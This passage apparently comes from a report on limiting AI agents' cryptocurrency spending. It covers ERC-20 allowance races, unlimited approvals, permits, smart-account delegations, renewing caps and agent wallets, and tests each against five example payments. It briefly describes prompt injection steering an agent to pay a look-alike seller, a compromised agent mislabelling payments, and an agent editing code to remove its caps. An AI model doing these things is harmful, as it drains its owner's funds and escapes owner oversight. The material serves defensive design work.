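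2. The supplier sends a `transferFrom` call for the full 100 and offers a higher fee so that it runs first. The allowance falls to 0.
3. The office's transaction runs and sets the allowance to 50.
4. The supplier draws 50 more, for a total of 150.

If the office had left the allowance alone, the supplier could have drawn only 100. Trying to lower it raised the possible loss to 150. In general, when an allowance changes from N to M, a spender who uses the old allowance before the change takes effect can take N + M in total. *ERC-20 Contract Walk-Through* explains that Ethereum users control the order of their own transactions but not of other people's.

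`approve` sets the amount remaining, R, but the office meant to change the total, B. A cumulative cap of the form S + v ≤ B would avoid this problem, because with S at 100 and B lowered to 50, every further payment fails. Rahimian, Eskandari and Clark (2019) propose a similar fix in *Resolving the Multiple Withdrawal Attack on ERC20 Tokens*. Their token contract also records how much each spender has drawn and treats the approved amount as a lifetime total. The fix needs no new functions, so existing applications could use it, but tokens already on the blockchain can't easily switch to new code.

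The usual remedy, which Vogelsteller and Buterin's standard recommends to wallets and applications, is to set the allowance to 0 first and then to 50. The supplier can still draw 100 before the first change takes effect, so the office has to find out whether that happened before it approves the 50. The allowance will be 0 either way, but the office can check the token contract's log of transfers. Since the supplier is its only authorised spender, any withdrawal the office didn't make itself must be the supplier's. The log records only the sender, recipient and amount of each transfer, so, as Rahimian and colleagues point out, an owner with several authorised spenders can't always tell which of them made a withdrawal.

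Another remedy is to raise or lower the allowance by a stated amount instead of setting a new total. OpenZeppelin, a widely used library of contract code, once included a function for lowering allowances this way. If the supplier has already drawn its 100, subtracting 50 fails, and the supplier ends up with 100 instead of 150. OpenZeppelin dropped the function in version 5, primarily because it isn't part of the ERC-20 standard, according to an answer in the OpenZeppelin forum thread *Why increaseAllowance and decreaseAllowance are removed from v5.x?*.

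The attack requires a dishonest spender who watches for pending transactions. Many spenders are contracts, which can withdraw tokens only when their code allows it. Vladimirov and Khovratovich suggest that owners approve only people they trust or contracts whose published code does not contain the attack. The risk is minor for an office that approves $40 at a time for a known supplier, but greater for someone changing a large allowance for a stranger.

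### Why applications ask for unlimited approval

Each call to `approve` is a transaction with its own fee, which the sender pays per unit of gas, Ethereum's measure of work. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026) predicts that raising an allowance from zero in the token contract of a Uniswap trading pair takes about 46,000 gas: 21,000 for sending any transaction, 22,100 for storing the new value and about 3,000 for the rest. The prediction matched all 453 transactions of this type that it was compared against.

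An exact allowance returns to zero after each payment, so an agent that places a hundred orders has to approve a hundred times, which uses about 4.6 million gas, whereas an unlimited allowance needs only one approval. By the same formula, changing an allowance directly uses about 29,000 gas, while setting it to zero first to guard against the race condition uses about 70,000 over two transactions.

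To request unlimited approval, an application asks for the largest number that the amount field can hold, 2²⁵⁶ − 1. The token contracts that You et al. tested treat this value as infinite and don't reduce it when the spender withdraws tokens. The maximum loss, which the first section defined as the smaller of the balance and the remaining allowance, is then the whole balance, including any tokens the owner deposits later.

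Thieves have exploited token approvals in two ways. Some persuade people to approve a malicious application. UniCat, which promised profits on deposits of a token called UNI, took more than $140,000 worth of UNI in 2020. Unlimited approval let it take even tokens that users had not deposited. Other thieves find a flaw in a legitimate application and use its permissions. In February 2021, an attacker took over $15 million in tokens that users had approved for Furucombo, a trading service. *Penny Wise and Pound Foolish* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), the first systematic measurement of unlimited approval, describes both cases.

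### How many approvals were unlimited

Wang and colleagues downloaded every Ethereum transaction up to 31 July 2021 and used the function's identifying code to find direct calls to `approve`. They excluded calls for tokens that represent unique items, which use the same function. This left 25.4 million approvals, of which 15.2 million (60%) were unlimited. Only 1.8% set an allowance to zero, which is how an owner revokes one.

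The 60% figure for unlimited approvals is conservative because it includes only those for the largest possible number or the token's entire supply. Another 23% of approvals were for amounts above 2²⁴⁸, which no owner could hold. Counting those as unlimited too would leave about 15% of approvals with a meaningful limit.

Wang and colleagues measured the value at risk as the smaller of the allowance and the balance for each combination of owner, spender and token. The total for three dollar-pegged tokens, USDC, USDT and DAI, generally rose through the year to July 2021, especially for USDT. They classed 22% of these tokens' users as "high risk", meaning they had both an outstanding allowance and some money in the account. About another 75% had an allowance but an empty account, so their next deposit would be exposed.

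"High risk" here describes exposure, not the likelihood of theft, so someone with $10 and an allowance for a well-tested exchange falls into the same group as someone who has approved a thief. Losses can still be very large. In December 2021, users of Badger, an investment application, lost $120 million after an attacker altered its website so that they approved the attacker's addresses.

The users had often not chosen an unlimited amount. All 22 applications in the study requested it by default, and only two of them, along with three of the nine wallets, let the user change the amount. The applications Curve and Yearn displayed the amount of the intended payment but prepared an unlimited approval. Of about 1.5 million records of how users approved and spent tokens, only 0.2% showed what the researchers considered good practice: approving the exact amount and spending it, or revoking the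 allowance afterwards.

These figures are now more than five years old. *WalletProbe* (2025) counted 1,146,213 unlimited approvals on Ethereum between April 2024 and April 2025. The count shows that the practice continued, but not whether it became a larger or smaller share of all approvals, or how much money was involved. It covers only `approve` transactions, not approvals by signature. *WalletProbe* also found that twenty browser wallets warned users about one function that grants unlimited access, but not about `approve` when it had the same effect.

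### Approval by signature

*ERC-2612* (Lundfall, 2020), also known as EIP-2612, describes a `permit` function that a token contract can add so that owners can set allowances by signing a message instead of sending a transaction. The message contains the owner, the spender, the amount, a deadline and a nonce, a number that prevents reuse of the signature. Anyone may submit the message, and the contract sets the allowance if the signature is valid and the deadline hasn't passed.

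Signing a permit costs nothing, and whoever submits it pays the fee. The owner therefore no longer saves money by approving an unlimited amount, and can sign for $40 each time.

The deadline limits only when someone can submit the permit. If the office signs a permit with a Friday deadline and the supplier submits it on Thursday, the resulting allowance has no expiry, and the supplier can still draw on it three weeks later. Lundfall mentions one token, Stake, whose version does stop withdrawals after the expiry date. The nonce prevents the signature from being reused, but the supplier could still draw down the allowance in ten payments of $4. A permit overwrites the previous allowance, so the race applies here too.

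Many tokens have no `permit` function. For these, the token exchange Uniswap built a shared contract called Permit2. ChainSecurity's *Uniswap Permit2 Audit* describes it as an intermediate layer for signed approvals. The owner first approves Permit2 with an ordinary `approve` call. In the procedure described by PancakeSwap, another exchange, this approval is for an infinite amount. After that, Permit2 moves tokens only with a further permission from the owner.

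The first form, in Uniswap's *Allowance Transfer*, is a reusable allowance with an expiration. Withdrawals must happen before it expires, whereas the deadline on an ordinary permit only limits when the permit can be submitted. A signed request for this allowance also has a separate submission deadline. The second form, in Uniswap's *Signature Transfer*, is a signature that can be used once, before a deadline, to withdraw up to a maximum amount. If the office signs for $40 and the supplier takes $38, the supplier can't use the same signature to take the remaining $2.

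In both forms, the spender supplies the recipient's address. A one-time signature can cover extra data, called a witness, which could include the recipient or details of the order. Permit2 checks that the owner signed this data but doesn't act on it, so the witness restricts the payment only if the spender's own contract enforces it. Uniswap also warns that if a contract using Permit2 accepts any valid signature without checking who submitted it, an attacker can submit somebody else's signature and redirect the tokens.

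Permit2 still relies on an unlimited approval, which Uniswap says typically remains valid indefinitely, but users grant it to one contract instead of to each application. This is an improvement if Permit2's code is sound, but a serious flaw would expose the tokens of everyone who had approved it. ChainSecurity rated Permit2's functional correctness and signature handling highly, though it found a possible race condition on approvals there too.

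*Signed but Unbound* (2026) compares these permissions by what they leave open. Exact approvals, unlimited approvals, permits and one-time Permit2 transfers without a witness all fail to fix the recipient or tie the payment to an order. Of the four, only the Permit2 transfer prevents late use. (A later section covers an experiment that tests such permissions against what the buyer approved.)

### The five test payments against a $40 allowance

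Suppose the office grants the approved supplier an allowance of 40 USDC, once, for the printer paper. The table also shows the signed alternatives for the same amount, each with a Friday deadline or expiry. The supplier submits the permit as soon as it arrives.

| Test payment | `approve` | EIP-2612 permit | Permit2 allowance | Permit2 one-time signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The right order | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
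| 2. A gift card from the same supplier | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 3. Payment to a look-alike seller | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 4. Five payments by a retry loop | Only the first passes | Only the first passes | Only the first passes | Only the first passes |
| 5. The right order, three weeks late | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Most that the supplier can draw | $40, at any time | $40, at any time | $40 by Friday | $40 by Friday |

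The gift card purchase goes through because the token contract has no information about what the supplier is selling. The contract has no chargeback procedure either, so the office would have to ask the supplier for a refund.

The look-alike seller cannot take the money because its address has no allowance. But if the agent holds the key to the office's account, a prompt injection can make it grant that address an allowance or transfer the money there directly.

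In the retry loop, the first payment of $38 leaves only $2 of the allowance, so the second payment fails. But buying with tokens usually takes two steps, an approval and then a draw, and a carelessly written program may repeat both on each retry. Each new call to `approve(supplier, 40)` then resets the allowance to $40, and all five payments go through, for a total of $190. A new Permit2 signature with a new nonce has the same effect. As with single-use cards, the $40 limit holds only if the agent can't renew it.

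With a plain `approve` or a permit, the office can stop the late payment only by revoking the allowance. It would have to send `approve(supplier, 0)` on Friday evening and pay another fee, and the supplier could still draw the money before that transaction ran.

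## Smart accounts with caps that renew each period

A single private key controls an ordinary Ethereum account. A smart account is a program on the blockchain that holds tokens and carries out only requests that meet the conditions in its code. It can therefore enforce terms that a token allowance lacks, such as an expiry date or a fixed recipient. Algithami describes this as decoupling the authorisation of a transaction from ownership of the key.

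The office can keep its existing address because a feature called EIP-7702 lets an ordinary account install code when its owner signs an authorisation naming the contract to use. You et al. treat an authorisation for unknown code as unlimited power over every asset in the account.

### How the account checks a request

Ethereum's *ERC-4337* is a standard for sending requests to smart accounts. Suppose the office keeps 1,000 USDC in one, and the agent wants to pay the supplier 38:

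1. The agent signs a request called a user operation. It names the office's account and contains the call to make, along with a nonce.
2. A bundler, a service that collects these requests, puts several of them into one transaction and sends it to a shared contract called the EntryPoint.
3. The EntryPoint calls a function named `validateUserOp` on the office's account. The account's code checks the signature, applies any other tests its developers have written, and returns the times between which the request is valid.
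4. If the account accepts, the EntryPoint calls it again and the account makes the payment. If the account rejects the request, the EntryPoint skips the payment.

The standard lets each account define what counts as a valid signature, so an account can accept more than one key. A session key is a second key with narrower powers than the owner's. The office keeps the owner's key and gives the agent only the session key. Eco's *ERC-7715 Session Keys 2026* explains that the user approves the key once, and the application can then send transactions without asking each time. Someone who steals the session key gets only its powers, provided that these don't include changing the account's settings.

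The EntryPoint validates every request in a bundle before it executes any of them, which causes a problem for cumulative caps. If the account reads the total S during validation and updates it during execution, two payments in one bundle can both pass against the old total, as in the first section's example of simultaneous requests. To prevent this, the account can add each amount to S during validation, though it will then count payments that later fail, or it can check the cap during execution, just before the money moves.

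Another reason to enforce a cap that renews each period during execution is that Ethereum's *ERC-7562* bars validation code, but not execution code, from reading the current time. Without the time, the account can't determine which period a payment falls in.

### A delegation and its conditions

*ERC-7710* (McPeck, Finlay and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard way for a smart account, the delegator, to let another account, the delegate, use some of its powers. A contract called the Delegation Manager mediates between them. In the printer paper example, the delegator is the office's smart account and the delegate is the agent's session account, which can be an ordinary account with its own key.

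*ERC-7715* (Isailovic, Rein and colleagues, 2024), a companion Ethereum draft, covers how an application asks a wallet for such a permission. The request names the blockchain, the session account, the type of permission and any rules. The draft defines only one type of rule, an expiry date. Wallets and later standards have to supply the rest, so an application first asks which types a wallet supports. In the draft's sample reply, the wallet can put an expiry date on an allowance in the blockchain's own currency but not on a token allowance.

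The wallet may also grant a different permission from the one the application requested. In the standard's example, the granted allowance is 65,536 times the requested one, and the expiry date is missing. The numbers are presumably placeholders, but the example shows why the office should check the permission the wallet returns.

MetaMask, an Ethereum wallet, has built a delegation system on ERC-7710 in which each condition is a separate contract. In the procedure described in MetaMask's *Delegation*, the office signs a delegation with a list of conditions and sends it to the agent. To pay, the agent submits the delegation and the proposed call to the Delegation Manager, which checks the office's signature and then calls each condition contract in turn. The office's account makes the payment only if every check passes. The condition contracts can then run again to check the result, and a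 failure at that stage undoes the payment.

A delegation without conditions lets the delegate make the account do anything. Each condition removes some of that power:

| Condition | What it restricts | What it leaves open on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Total amount | Transfers of one token, up to a lifetime total | Recipient and time |
| Amount per period | Transfers of one token, up to a total that renews | Recipient, time and lifetime total |
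| Target contract | Which contracts the account may call | What the calls do |
| Method | Which functions the account may call | The recipient and amount in each call |
| Fixed argument | One part of the call, such as the recipient | Everything else in the call |
| Time | When the call may run | Recipient and amount |
| Number of calls | How often the delegate may use the permission | The size and recipient of each payment |

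According to You and colleagues, the first two conditions in the table keep a record from one payment to the next, so the limit holds for the whole series. But each delegation has its own record, so two delegations of $25 a week allow $50 a week. Both conditions are counterexamples to one survey's claim that authorisation does not account for cumulative spending. The survey's own taxonomy also lists cumulative bounds.

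A delegate can pass on part of its permission, for example to a second agent. In MetaMask's system, the new delegation inherits every existing condition and can only add more. The office should also make sure that the delegation names a delegate, because anyone can use a delegation that doesn't.

Ethereum's *ERC-7710* lists "bounded permissions to AI agents" among the uses of delegation. It also tells developers to simulate each payment first and consider retrying with "escalating permission requests" if the simulation fails. An agent built this way asks for a larger cap whenever it reaches the old one. The cap then depends on whoever answers these requests, and it no longer limits spending if that person approves them out of habit.

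### Why the recipient and the method go together

A cap without a fixed recipient lets the agent pay anyone, as a token allowance does. Fixing the recipient prevents this only if the delegation also restricts which methods the agent can call.

To limit payments to one supplier, the office has to specify the bytes of the call that hold the recipient's address. A call to `transfer(to, value)` consists of four bytes that identify the function, then 32 bytes for the recipient and 32 for the amount. In MetaMask's system, the office gives a starting position of 4 and the supplier's address, padded to 32 bytes. The condition contract rejects any call with different bytes in that position. MetaMask recommends this method for fixed-length values and warns that checking variable-length ones, such as text, is tedious and error-prone.

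The weakness is that `approve(spender, value)` has the same argument layout as `transfer(to, value)`. Suppose the delegation allows calls to the USDC contract until Friday and only requires that the first argument be the supplier's address. The agent can then call `approve` to give the supplier an allowance for the whole balance, and the call passes the check because the supplier's address is the first argument. The supplier can then send the money to any address, even after Friday, since the allowance remains valid after the delegation expires.

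Adding the total-amount condition closes this gap, since it permits only `transfer`. You and colleagues conclude that a permission for an agent's payments needs a limit on the amount, a fixed recipient with `transfer` as the only method, and a time limit. (A later section covers their experiment, which includes delegations that lack one or more of these.)

### How much a renewing cap permits

A renewing cap suits purchases that recur, because the office signs once and doesn't have to approve a new amount every week. However, the weekly figure is not the most that the agent can spend. If the cap is p per period and the permission touches n periods, even briefly, then

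total ≤ p × n.

Suppose the office gives its agent $25 a week for postage, with a cap that renews at midnight on Sunday. If the permission lasts seven days, from noon on Wednesday to noon the following Wednesday, it overlaps two periods, so the agent can spend $50. It can even spend the full $50 within two minutes, $25 just before midnight on Sunday and $25 just after.

A permission that lasts w can overlap at most w/d, rounded up to a whole number, plus one periods of length d. If the cap renews each period, a seven-day permission with a weekly cap can therefore allow twice the intended amount. With a $25 weekly cap, a 52-week permission can allow $25 more than the intended $1,300.

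The office can avoid the extra period by starting the first period when the permission begins. The seven days then fit exactly into one weekly period, so the agent can spend only $25. This requires a cap with its own start date, as in MetaMask's system, rather than one tied to the calendar week.

Two similar examples from MetaMask allow very different totals. In *Constrain scope*, Alice lets Bob spend a total of up to 10 USDC within seven days. In *Advanced Permissions (ERC-7715)*, a user lets an application spend up to 10 USDC a day for a month. In a 30-day month, that comes to 300 USDC, or 310 USDC if the permission overlaps 31 daily periods. You et al. point out that "p per day" understates what the agent can spend when the user meant to approve a single amount.

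Without an expiry date, n has no limit, and neither does the total. The first section's formula for the maximum loss needs a small change to cover this. Let s be the amount already spent in the current period and m the number of later periods that the permission touches:

further loss ≤ min(balance, (p − s) + p × m).

The balance here includes any later deposits. An attacker who controls an agent unnoticed for a year could steal about $1,300 under the $25 weekly cap, but would need at least several months to steal more than $500. The slow pace helps only if someone reviews the payments and can revoke the permission.

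The office can also combine a weekly cap with a lifetime cap. A payment must satisfy every condition, so the smaller limit applies. With caps of $25 a week and $100 in total, the agent can spend at most $50 in any seven days and $100 over the life of the permission.

### Fixed periods and rolling windows

The doubling at midnight comes from fixed periods, in which the counter returns to zero at set times. A rolling window instead looks back over the last d days from each payment:

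allow if (payments in the last d days) + v ≤ p.

With a $25 cap over a rolling seven-day window, an agent that spends $25 at 23:59 on Sunday cannot make another payment until the following Sunday night. The agent can never spend more than $25 in any seven-day period.

Fixed periods are common on blockchains because they need little storage. The contract stores three settings (the amount, the length of a period and the start date) and two numbers that change (the latest period in which the agent paid and the total paid in that period). Its storage doesn't grow with the number of payments. Once both changing numbers have been stored, a payment updates at most those two. Each update uses about 5,000 gas under the gas schedule used for the previous section's figures.

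To enforce a limit over a rolling window, a contract needs the time and amount of every payment in that window. Saving a new record costs about 22,100 gas, even if both values fit into one storage slot, and reading each old record costs 2,100. If an agent has made 100 payments in the past week, reading the records alone would cost 210,000 gas, more than four times the cost of the token approval in the previous section. With enough records, the check could exceed the gas limit for a block, and the account could no longer make payments. A contract can keep a running total and subtract old payments as they leave the window, but it still has to store every recent record, and after a period with few payments it may have to clear many old records at once.

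Daily counters are a cheaper way to approximate a rolling window. To keep spending within $25 over any seven days, the contract adds up spending from the current day and the previous seven. This takes eight counters, however many payments there are. The contract may count a payment against the cap for up to a day too long, so it will sometimes refuse a purchase that an exact rolling window would allow.

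The office could also keep the fixed weekly period and halve the cap to $12.50. The agent could then spend no more than $25 in any seven days, because seven days overlap at most two periods. But it could never make a $20 purchase. For an office that buys postage, it's simpler to accept that the agent may spend $50 within seven days and to set a lifetime cap as well.

Some wallets offer a stream, in which the available amount grows every second. MetaMask's *Get supported permissions* includes one for a blockchain's own currency. A stream of $25 a week has no midnight renewal to exploit, and it needs only a few stored numbers. But if it has no ceiling, unspent allowance builds up, and after four weeks without spending an attacker could take $100 at once. With MetaMask's fixed periods, unspent allowance expires at the end of each period.

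### ERC-8004 and spending limits

Another standard, ERC-8004, covers identity and reputation. Some surveys describe it this way, but one credits it with spending limits, even though the specification leaves payments outside its scope. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, propose three registries, which are public records on a blockchain. One identifies agents, another records what clients think of their work, and the third records the results of independent checks on that work. Singh (2026), in *ERC-8004*, a guide to the standard, describes the same three registries.

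The later text of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* includes an authorisation, with a number and an expiry date, that limits how many reviews a client may post about an agent. An agent can also list its wallet address, and a review can include proof of payment, but none of these features stops a payment.

A reputation record could still help the office choose a seller. For example, a developer could write a condition contract that refuses sellers with low scores. But ERC-8004 warns that fake reviewers can inflate an agent's reputation, so a look-alike seller might have a good score. For a known supplier, restricting payments to its known address takes less work and is more reliable.

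### The five test payments against a delegation

The table compares three delegations for USDC. The first has only a cap of $200 a month. The second has the same cap and allows payments only to the supplier's address. Neither has an expiry date. The third is for one order and allows at most $40 in total, payable only to the supplier, until the end of Friday.

| Test payment | Monthly cap only | Monthly cap and fixed recipient | One-order delegation |
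|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The right order | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 2. A gift card from the same supplier | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 3. Payment to a look-alike seller | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 4. Five payments by a retry loop | All five pass | All five pass | Only the first passes |
| 5. The right order, three weeks late | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Most that the agent can spend | $200 per month, with no end date | $200 per month, with no end date | $40 |

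Fixing the payment address stops the look-alike seller only if the address belongs to the supplier. As with single-use cards, the agent shouldn't choose the payee. The office should take the address from its own records rather than rely on a person to check it in the wallet's approval window, because that person is unlikely to notice a few wrong characters.

The one-order delegation stops the retry loop, as a $40 allowance does, but a renewing cap might not. With a cap of $40 a week, the agent could pay $38 at 23:58 on Sunday, lose the confirmation, and pay again after the cap renews at midnight, for a total of $76. A condition that allows only one call in total would prevent the second payment, whatever the cap.

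The late payment fails because the time condition, unlike the deadline on a signed permit, applies when the money moves. Even a payment the agent sends on Friday fails if it is still waiting to enter a block on Saturday.

No condition in the one-order delegation can detect the gift card, because a `transfer` call contains only a recipient and an amount. To rule it out, the office would need a supplier that sold through its own contract, with the product code as one of the arguments. If that contract took payment in the blockchain's own currency, a fixed-argument condition could require the code for printer paper without the agent having to grant an allowance.

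## Agent wallets with rules set by the owner

Several companies now sell wallets for agents and enforce the owner's rules themselves, whereas a smart account enforces them with code on a blockchain. The agent asks the company to sign a payment, and the company refuses if the payment breaks a rule. These wallets mostly hold stablecoins such as USDC, and the companies advertise them mainly for buying online services such as data and software tools, often for a few cents at a time.

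### How an x402 payment works

The wallets pay through x402, a protocol for charging for web requests. The name comes from "402 Payment Required", a status code for web servers that went unused before x402, according to PaymentsJournal's *Coinbase Unveils Agentic Wallets to Power Autonomous AI Spending and Investing*. By February 2026, x402 had handled over 50 million transactions, as Reppel and Nickerson (2026), in *Introducing Agentic Wallets*, report for Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange that launched it. If the office's paper supplier accepted x402, an order would run as follows:

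1. The agent sends the supplier's server a web request for a box of printer paper.
2. The server replies with the 402 code and a price demand, which states the amount, the token, the blockchain and the address to pay. It may offer a choice of tokens.
3. The agent picks an option and asks its wallet to sign an authorisation for $38. The wallet checks the owner's rules and signs if the payment passes.
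4. The agent retries the request with the signed authorisation attached.
5. The supplier hands the authorisation to a facilitator, a service that submits the payment to the blockchain. The payment settles, and the supplier confirms the order.

Fireblocks, which sells wallet infrastructure to businesses, explains that the agent needs no cryptocurrency for fees because the seller's facilitator handles settlement and its cost. The wallet has to apply its rules in the third step, before signing, because the seller can collect the money once the wallet has signed. Coinbase tells users that x402 payments are instant and that any refund depends on the seller.

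The seller also chooses the price. Coinbase gives agents one tool that checks what a service costs without paying and another that makes the request and pays automatically. If an agent uses only the second tool, a seller that raises its price from five cents to $5 gets $5, unless a per-transaction cap stops the payment. Some payment requests use a scheme called "upto", which lets the seller charge any amount up to a maximum the agent has signed for. Fireblocks advises owners to prefer exact amounts when they can't trust the website or the text the agent has read. A wallet that does allow "upto" payments should count the maximum against the cap.

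The agent can safely repeat the fourth step because the nonce ensures that the authorisation settles only once. But an agent that restarts the whole order pays twice, as with variable recurring payments.

### Caps in four companies' wallets

Coinbase's Agentic Wallet caps spending per payment and per session. In the version for AI assistants, the owner sets both caps in the wallet's interface, for example at $0.05 per payment and $5.00 per session, and Coinbase states that agents can't change them. Reppel and Nickerson add that the private keys stay in Coinbase's infrastructure, where the language model never sees them. A session cap limits the total loss only if something also limits the number of sessions, since twenty sessions at $5 each can cost $100.

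According to Coinbase, the agent in this version can pay only for x402 services and can't send money to an arbitrary address. This defeats a prompt injection that tells the agent to transfer its balance to a thief, but a thief can set up an x402 service and charge the agent for something worthless. A command-line version also lets the agent send money and trade tokens, so the owner depends more on the caps.

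Developers who build their own agents can use *SpendControls*, part of a Coinbase software library. They can cap each payment, cap total spending over a rolling window, and list the permitted payees, tokens and blockchains. The example in the documentation allows one cent per payment and five cents per 24 hours. Every setting is optional, and a per-payment cap applies only to the token it is set for. If the office caps USDC payments at $50, its agent could still pay €500 in a euro stablecoin, unless the office also lists USDC as the only permitted token. The library runs inside the developer's program, so an agent that can edit the program can also remove the caps.

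Circle, the company that issues USDC, requires owners who set spending limits to set four of them: per transaction, per day, per week and per month. None may be smaller than the one before it. Circle's *Command reference* describes the periods as rolling windows, so the agent can't double its spending around midnight as it can with fixed periods. The default limit is 100 USDC per month. Circle rejects any request that breaks a limit. Its overview, *Agent Wallets*, explains that the wallet's key consists of two shares, that both are needed to sign, and that the agent never has access to either.

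Circle's caps cover only USDC and its euro equivalent, EURC, although the wallet can hold other tokens. If an owner sets a limit for a single blockchain, the default still applies on the others, so an office that caps its agent at $50 a month on one blockchain might not realise that the agent can spend up to $100 on another.

When an agent asks Fireblocks to sign a payment, Fireblocks applies the company's rules before signing, so the rules hold even if an attacker takes over the computer that runs the agent. A company can cap each payment, cap the total per hour or day, list permitted recipients, and require a person's approval above a certain amount. Fireblocks' agent software has no spending cap, but it adds some checks, including a list of permitted seller websites. That list could catch a look-alike seller by its web address, but Fireblocks treats it as a second line of defence.

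Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, announced its agent wallets in August 2026. Customers could then only reserve a wallet name, and the service was due in the following months, according to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare gives AI agents wallets with built-in spending controls*. In Cloudflare's plan, a person or company holds an Account Wallet and creates a Virtual Wallet for each agent, with a spending cap, a limit per transaction and a list of approved merchants.

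| Wallet | Caps | What enforces them | Who can change them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase, for AI assistants | Per payment and per session | The wallet, outside the agent | The owner, in the wallet's interface |
| Coinbase, developer library | Per payment and per rolling window | The developer's own program | The developer |
| Circle | Per payment, day, week and month | Circle | The owner, with a code sent by email |
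| Fireblocks | Per payment and per hour or day | Fireblocks, before it signs | The company, ideally with two approvers |
| Cloudflare (as announced) | Per payment and in total | Cloudflare's wallet service | The holder of the Account Wallet |

### Eight checks before a signature

*AESP* publishes its full decision procedure, which none of these companies does. The protocol's policy engine compares each request with one policy at a time and runs up to eight checks in a fixed order. The table applies these checks to the printer-paper order, for an office with $1,000 in its wallet and no spending so far this month.

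| Check | The office's setting | Result for the $38 order |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Size of the payment | At most $50 | Passes |
| 2. Time of day | 09:00 to 17:00 | Passes at 11:00 |
| 3. Recipient | The supplier's address | Passes |
| 4. Blockchain | Ethereum only | Passes |
| 5. Method | `transfer` only | Passes |
| 6. First payment | A person reviews it | Goes to a person the first time, passes after that |
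| 7. Balance left over | At least $20 | Passes, with $962 left |
| 8. Budget | $200 per month | Passes, with $162 left |

If a check fails, the engine drops that policy and tries the agent's next one. It approves the payment as soon as one policy passes all its checks. If none does, the request goes to the owner's device, and the owner has 30 minutes by default to approve, change or reject it.

Checking the budget last makes sense because it is the only check that changes anything. When a payment passes this check, the engine reserves the amount. If the budget check came first, a payment to a forbidden address would tie up part of the budget until the engine released it.

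A payment is allowed only if it meets every condition of a single policy. Suppose one policy allows $50 per payment to the paper supplier and another allows $100 per payment to a courier. A $60 payment to the supplier fails the first policy because of the amount and the second because of the recipient.

Spending is totalled per agent, not per policy. If one policy has a cap of $100 a month and another has a cap of $200, the agent can spend at most $200 a month without the owner's approval, because each payment counts towards both caps. Two MetaMask delegations with the same caps would allow $300, because each keeps its own total.

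The sixth check is weaker than it sounds because it applies only until the agent has made one successful payment under the policy. If the policy lists ten suppliers, a person reviews the first payment to one of them, and the agent can then pay the other nine without review.

AESP also treats unlisted tokens more strictly than Coinbase's library does. A payment fails if the policy states no limit for its token. The engine doesn't convert between currencies, so an agent with limits of 200 USDC and 200 EURC can spend both amounts in full.

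The engine reads the amount and recipient from the payment it is about to sign. If it relied on the agent's description, a compromised agent could label a $5,000 payment as $38. When the engine can't interpret the data, it sends the request to the owner.

AESP has not yet reported test results. Its targets are to block at least 90% of unauthorised requests automatically and to hold up no more than 5% of legitimate ones. The planned test uses 1,000 attack requests and 500 legitimate ones. About 950 of the attacks are designed to break at least one rule, and all the legitimate requests comply with the rules, so the engine could meet both targets just by applying the rules correctly. The test would provide little evidence of whether the rules match what an owner wants. The remaining 50 or so attacks are more informative, because each payment passes every check on its own. One example is a rapid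 series of permitted payments that uses up the day's budget within minutes, much like the retry loop.

### Two $60 payments and a $100 budget

Reservation matters when requests arrive together, as in the first section's example. Suppose an agent with a daily budget of $100 sends two requests for $60 at the same moment:

| Event | Without reservation | With reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Check on the first request | $0 + $60 = $60, passes | $0 + $60 = $60, passes, and the engine reserves $60 |
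| Check on the second request | $0 + $60 = $60, passes | $60 + $60 = $120, fails |
| Total signed | $120 | $60 |

An attacker could exploit this by sending ten simultaneous requests for $60 each. All of them would pass against the old total, and only the wallet's balance would limit the loss. AESP prevents this by combining the check and the reservation. Klink, a small wallet project, accepts that its server may pass two payments on an outdated total. It relies on a second counter on the blockchain to reject the later one.

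When AESP returns a signature, the reservation becomes a permanent deduction. The engine releases the reserved money only if signing fails. A signed payment that hasn't settled still counts against the cap, because whoever holds the signature could still submit it. This makes the cap reliable but sometimes too strict. If a seller never collects a signed payment of $60, the agent has only $40 left for the day, although no money has moved.

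### A small balance as a cap

The simplest way to cap an agent's spending is to keep little money in its wallet. Fireblocks describes the balance as a hard ceiling and recommends funding each agent only to its working budget, with regular top-ups. The ceiling holds even if every other rule is misconfigured. Fireblocks also recommends that a company with many agents give each one a separate wallet, so that an attacker who takes over one agent can't spend the others' money.

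If the office tops the wallet up to an amount W and refills it k times, then

total spending ≤ W × (k + 1).

If a wallet starts with $50 and is refilled to $50 every Monday, the agent can spend at most $250 from the starting balance and the first four refills. This schedule works like a spending cap that resets at fixed intervals, and it has the same weakness around each reset. Refilling the wallet automatically whenever the balance runs low would remove the limit, because the agent could then drain the account that supplies the money.

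A small balance also protects the owner from simultaneous requests. An agent with $100 in its wallet may sign two payments of $60, but the blockchain will settle only one. A seller that delivers before settlement bears the risk of not being paid. Fireblocks' agent software can check the balance before it asks for a signature. This check doesn't limit spending, because a wallet with enough money pays whatever the seller demands unless another rule forbids it.

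A small wallet balance, like a low per-transaction cap, prevents the agent from making an occasional larger purchase, such as a $180 printer part, until a person intervenes. The agent can also send the entire balance to anyone in a single payment unless the owner has set further rules.

### Two thefts tested against Circle's rules

The thefts from users of Badger and Furucombo, described in the section on token allowances, show which losses a wallet's rules can and can't prevent. The victims were people, but an agent could make the same requests.

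In the $120 million Badger theft, users approved an attacker's addresses as spenders. Circle's caps count a token approval at its full amount, so an unlimited approval would exceed any cap and fail. Suppose a user held 100,000 USDC in a wallet with caps of $50 per payment and $200 per month. The attacker could still have obtained four $50 approvals that month, but the user would have lost $200 instead of $100,000.

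That comparison makes the cap look too effective, because Badger was an investment application. A user who wanted to deposit $50,000 would have needed a cap of at least $50,000, which would also have allowed a fraudulent approval of that size. A list of permitted recipients would have worked better. For approvals of USDC and EURC, Circle checks the spender's address against the list, so it would have rejected the attacker's address whatever the amount. Neither the caps nor the recipient list applies to other tokens. Circle also offers a list of permitted contracts, but this rule checks only which contract the wallet calls, not the spender, so it would block a fraudulent approval of another token only if the owner had left that token's contract off the list.

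Furucombo's attacker used allowances that users had already granted. A cap would have helped only if it had been in force when users granted them, because it would have kept the allowances small. Circle warns that its rules cover only requests sent through Circle and do not revoke existing allowances, which a spender can use without going through Circle's checks.

### Who can raise the limit

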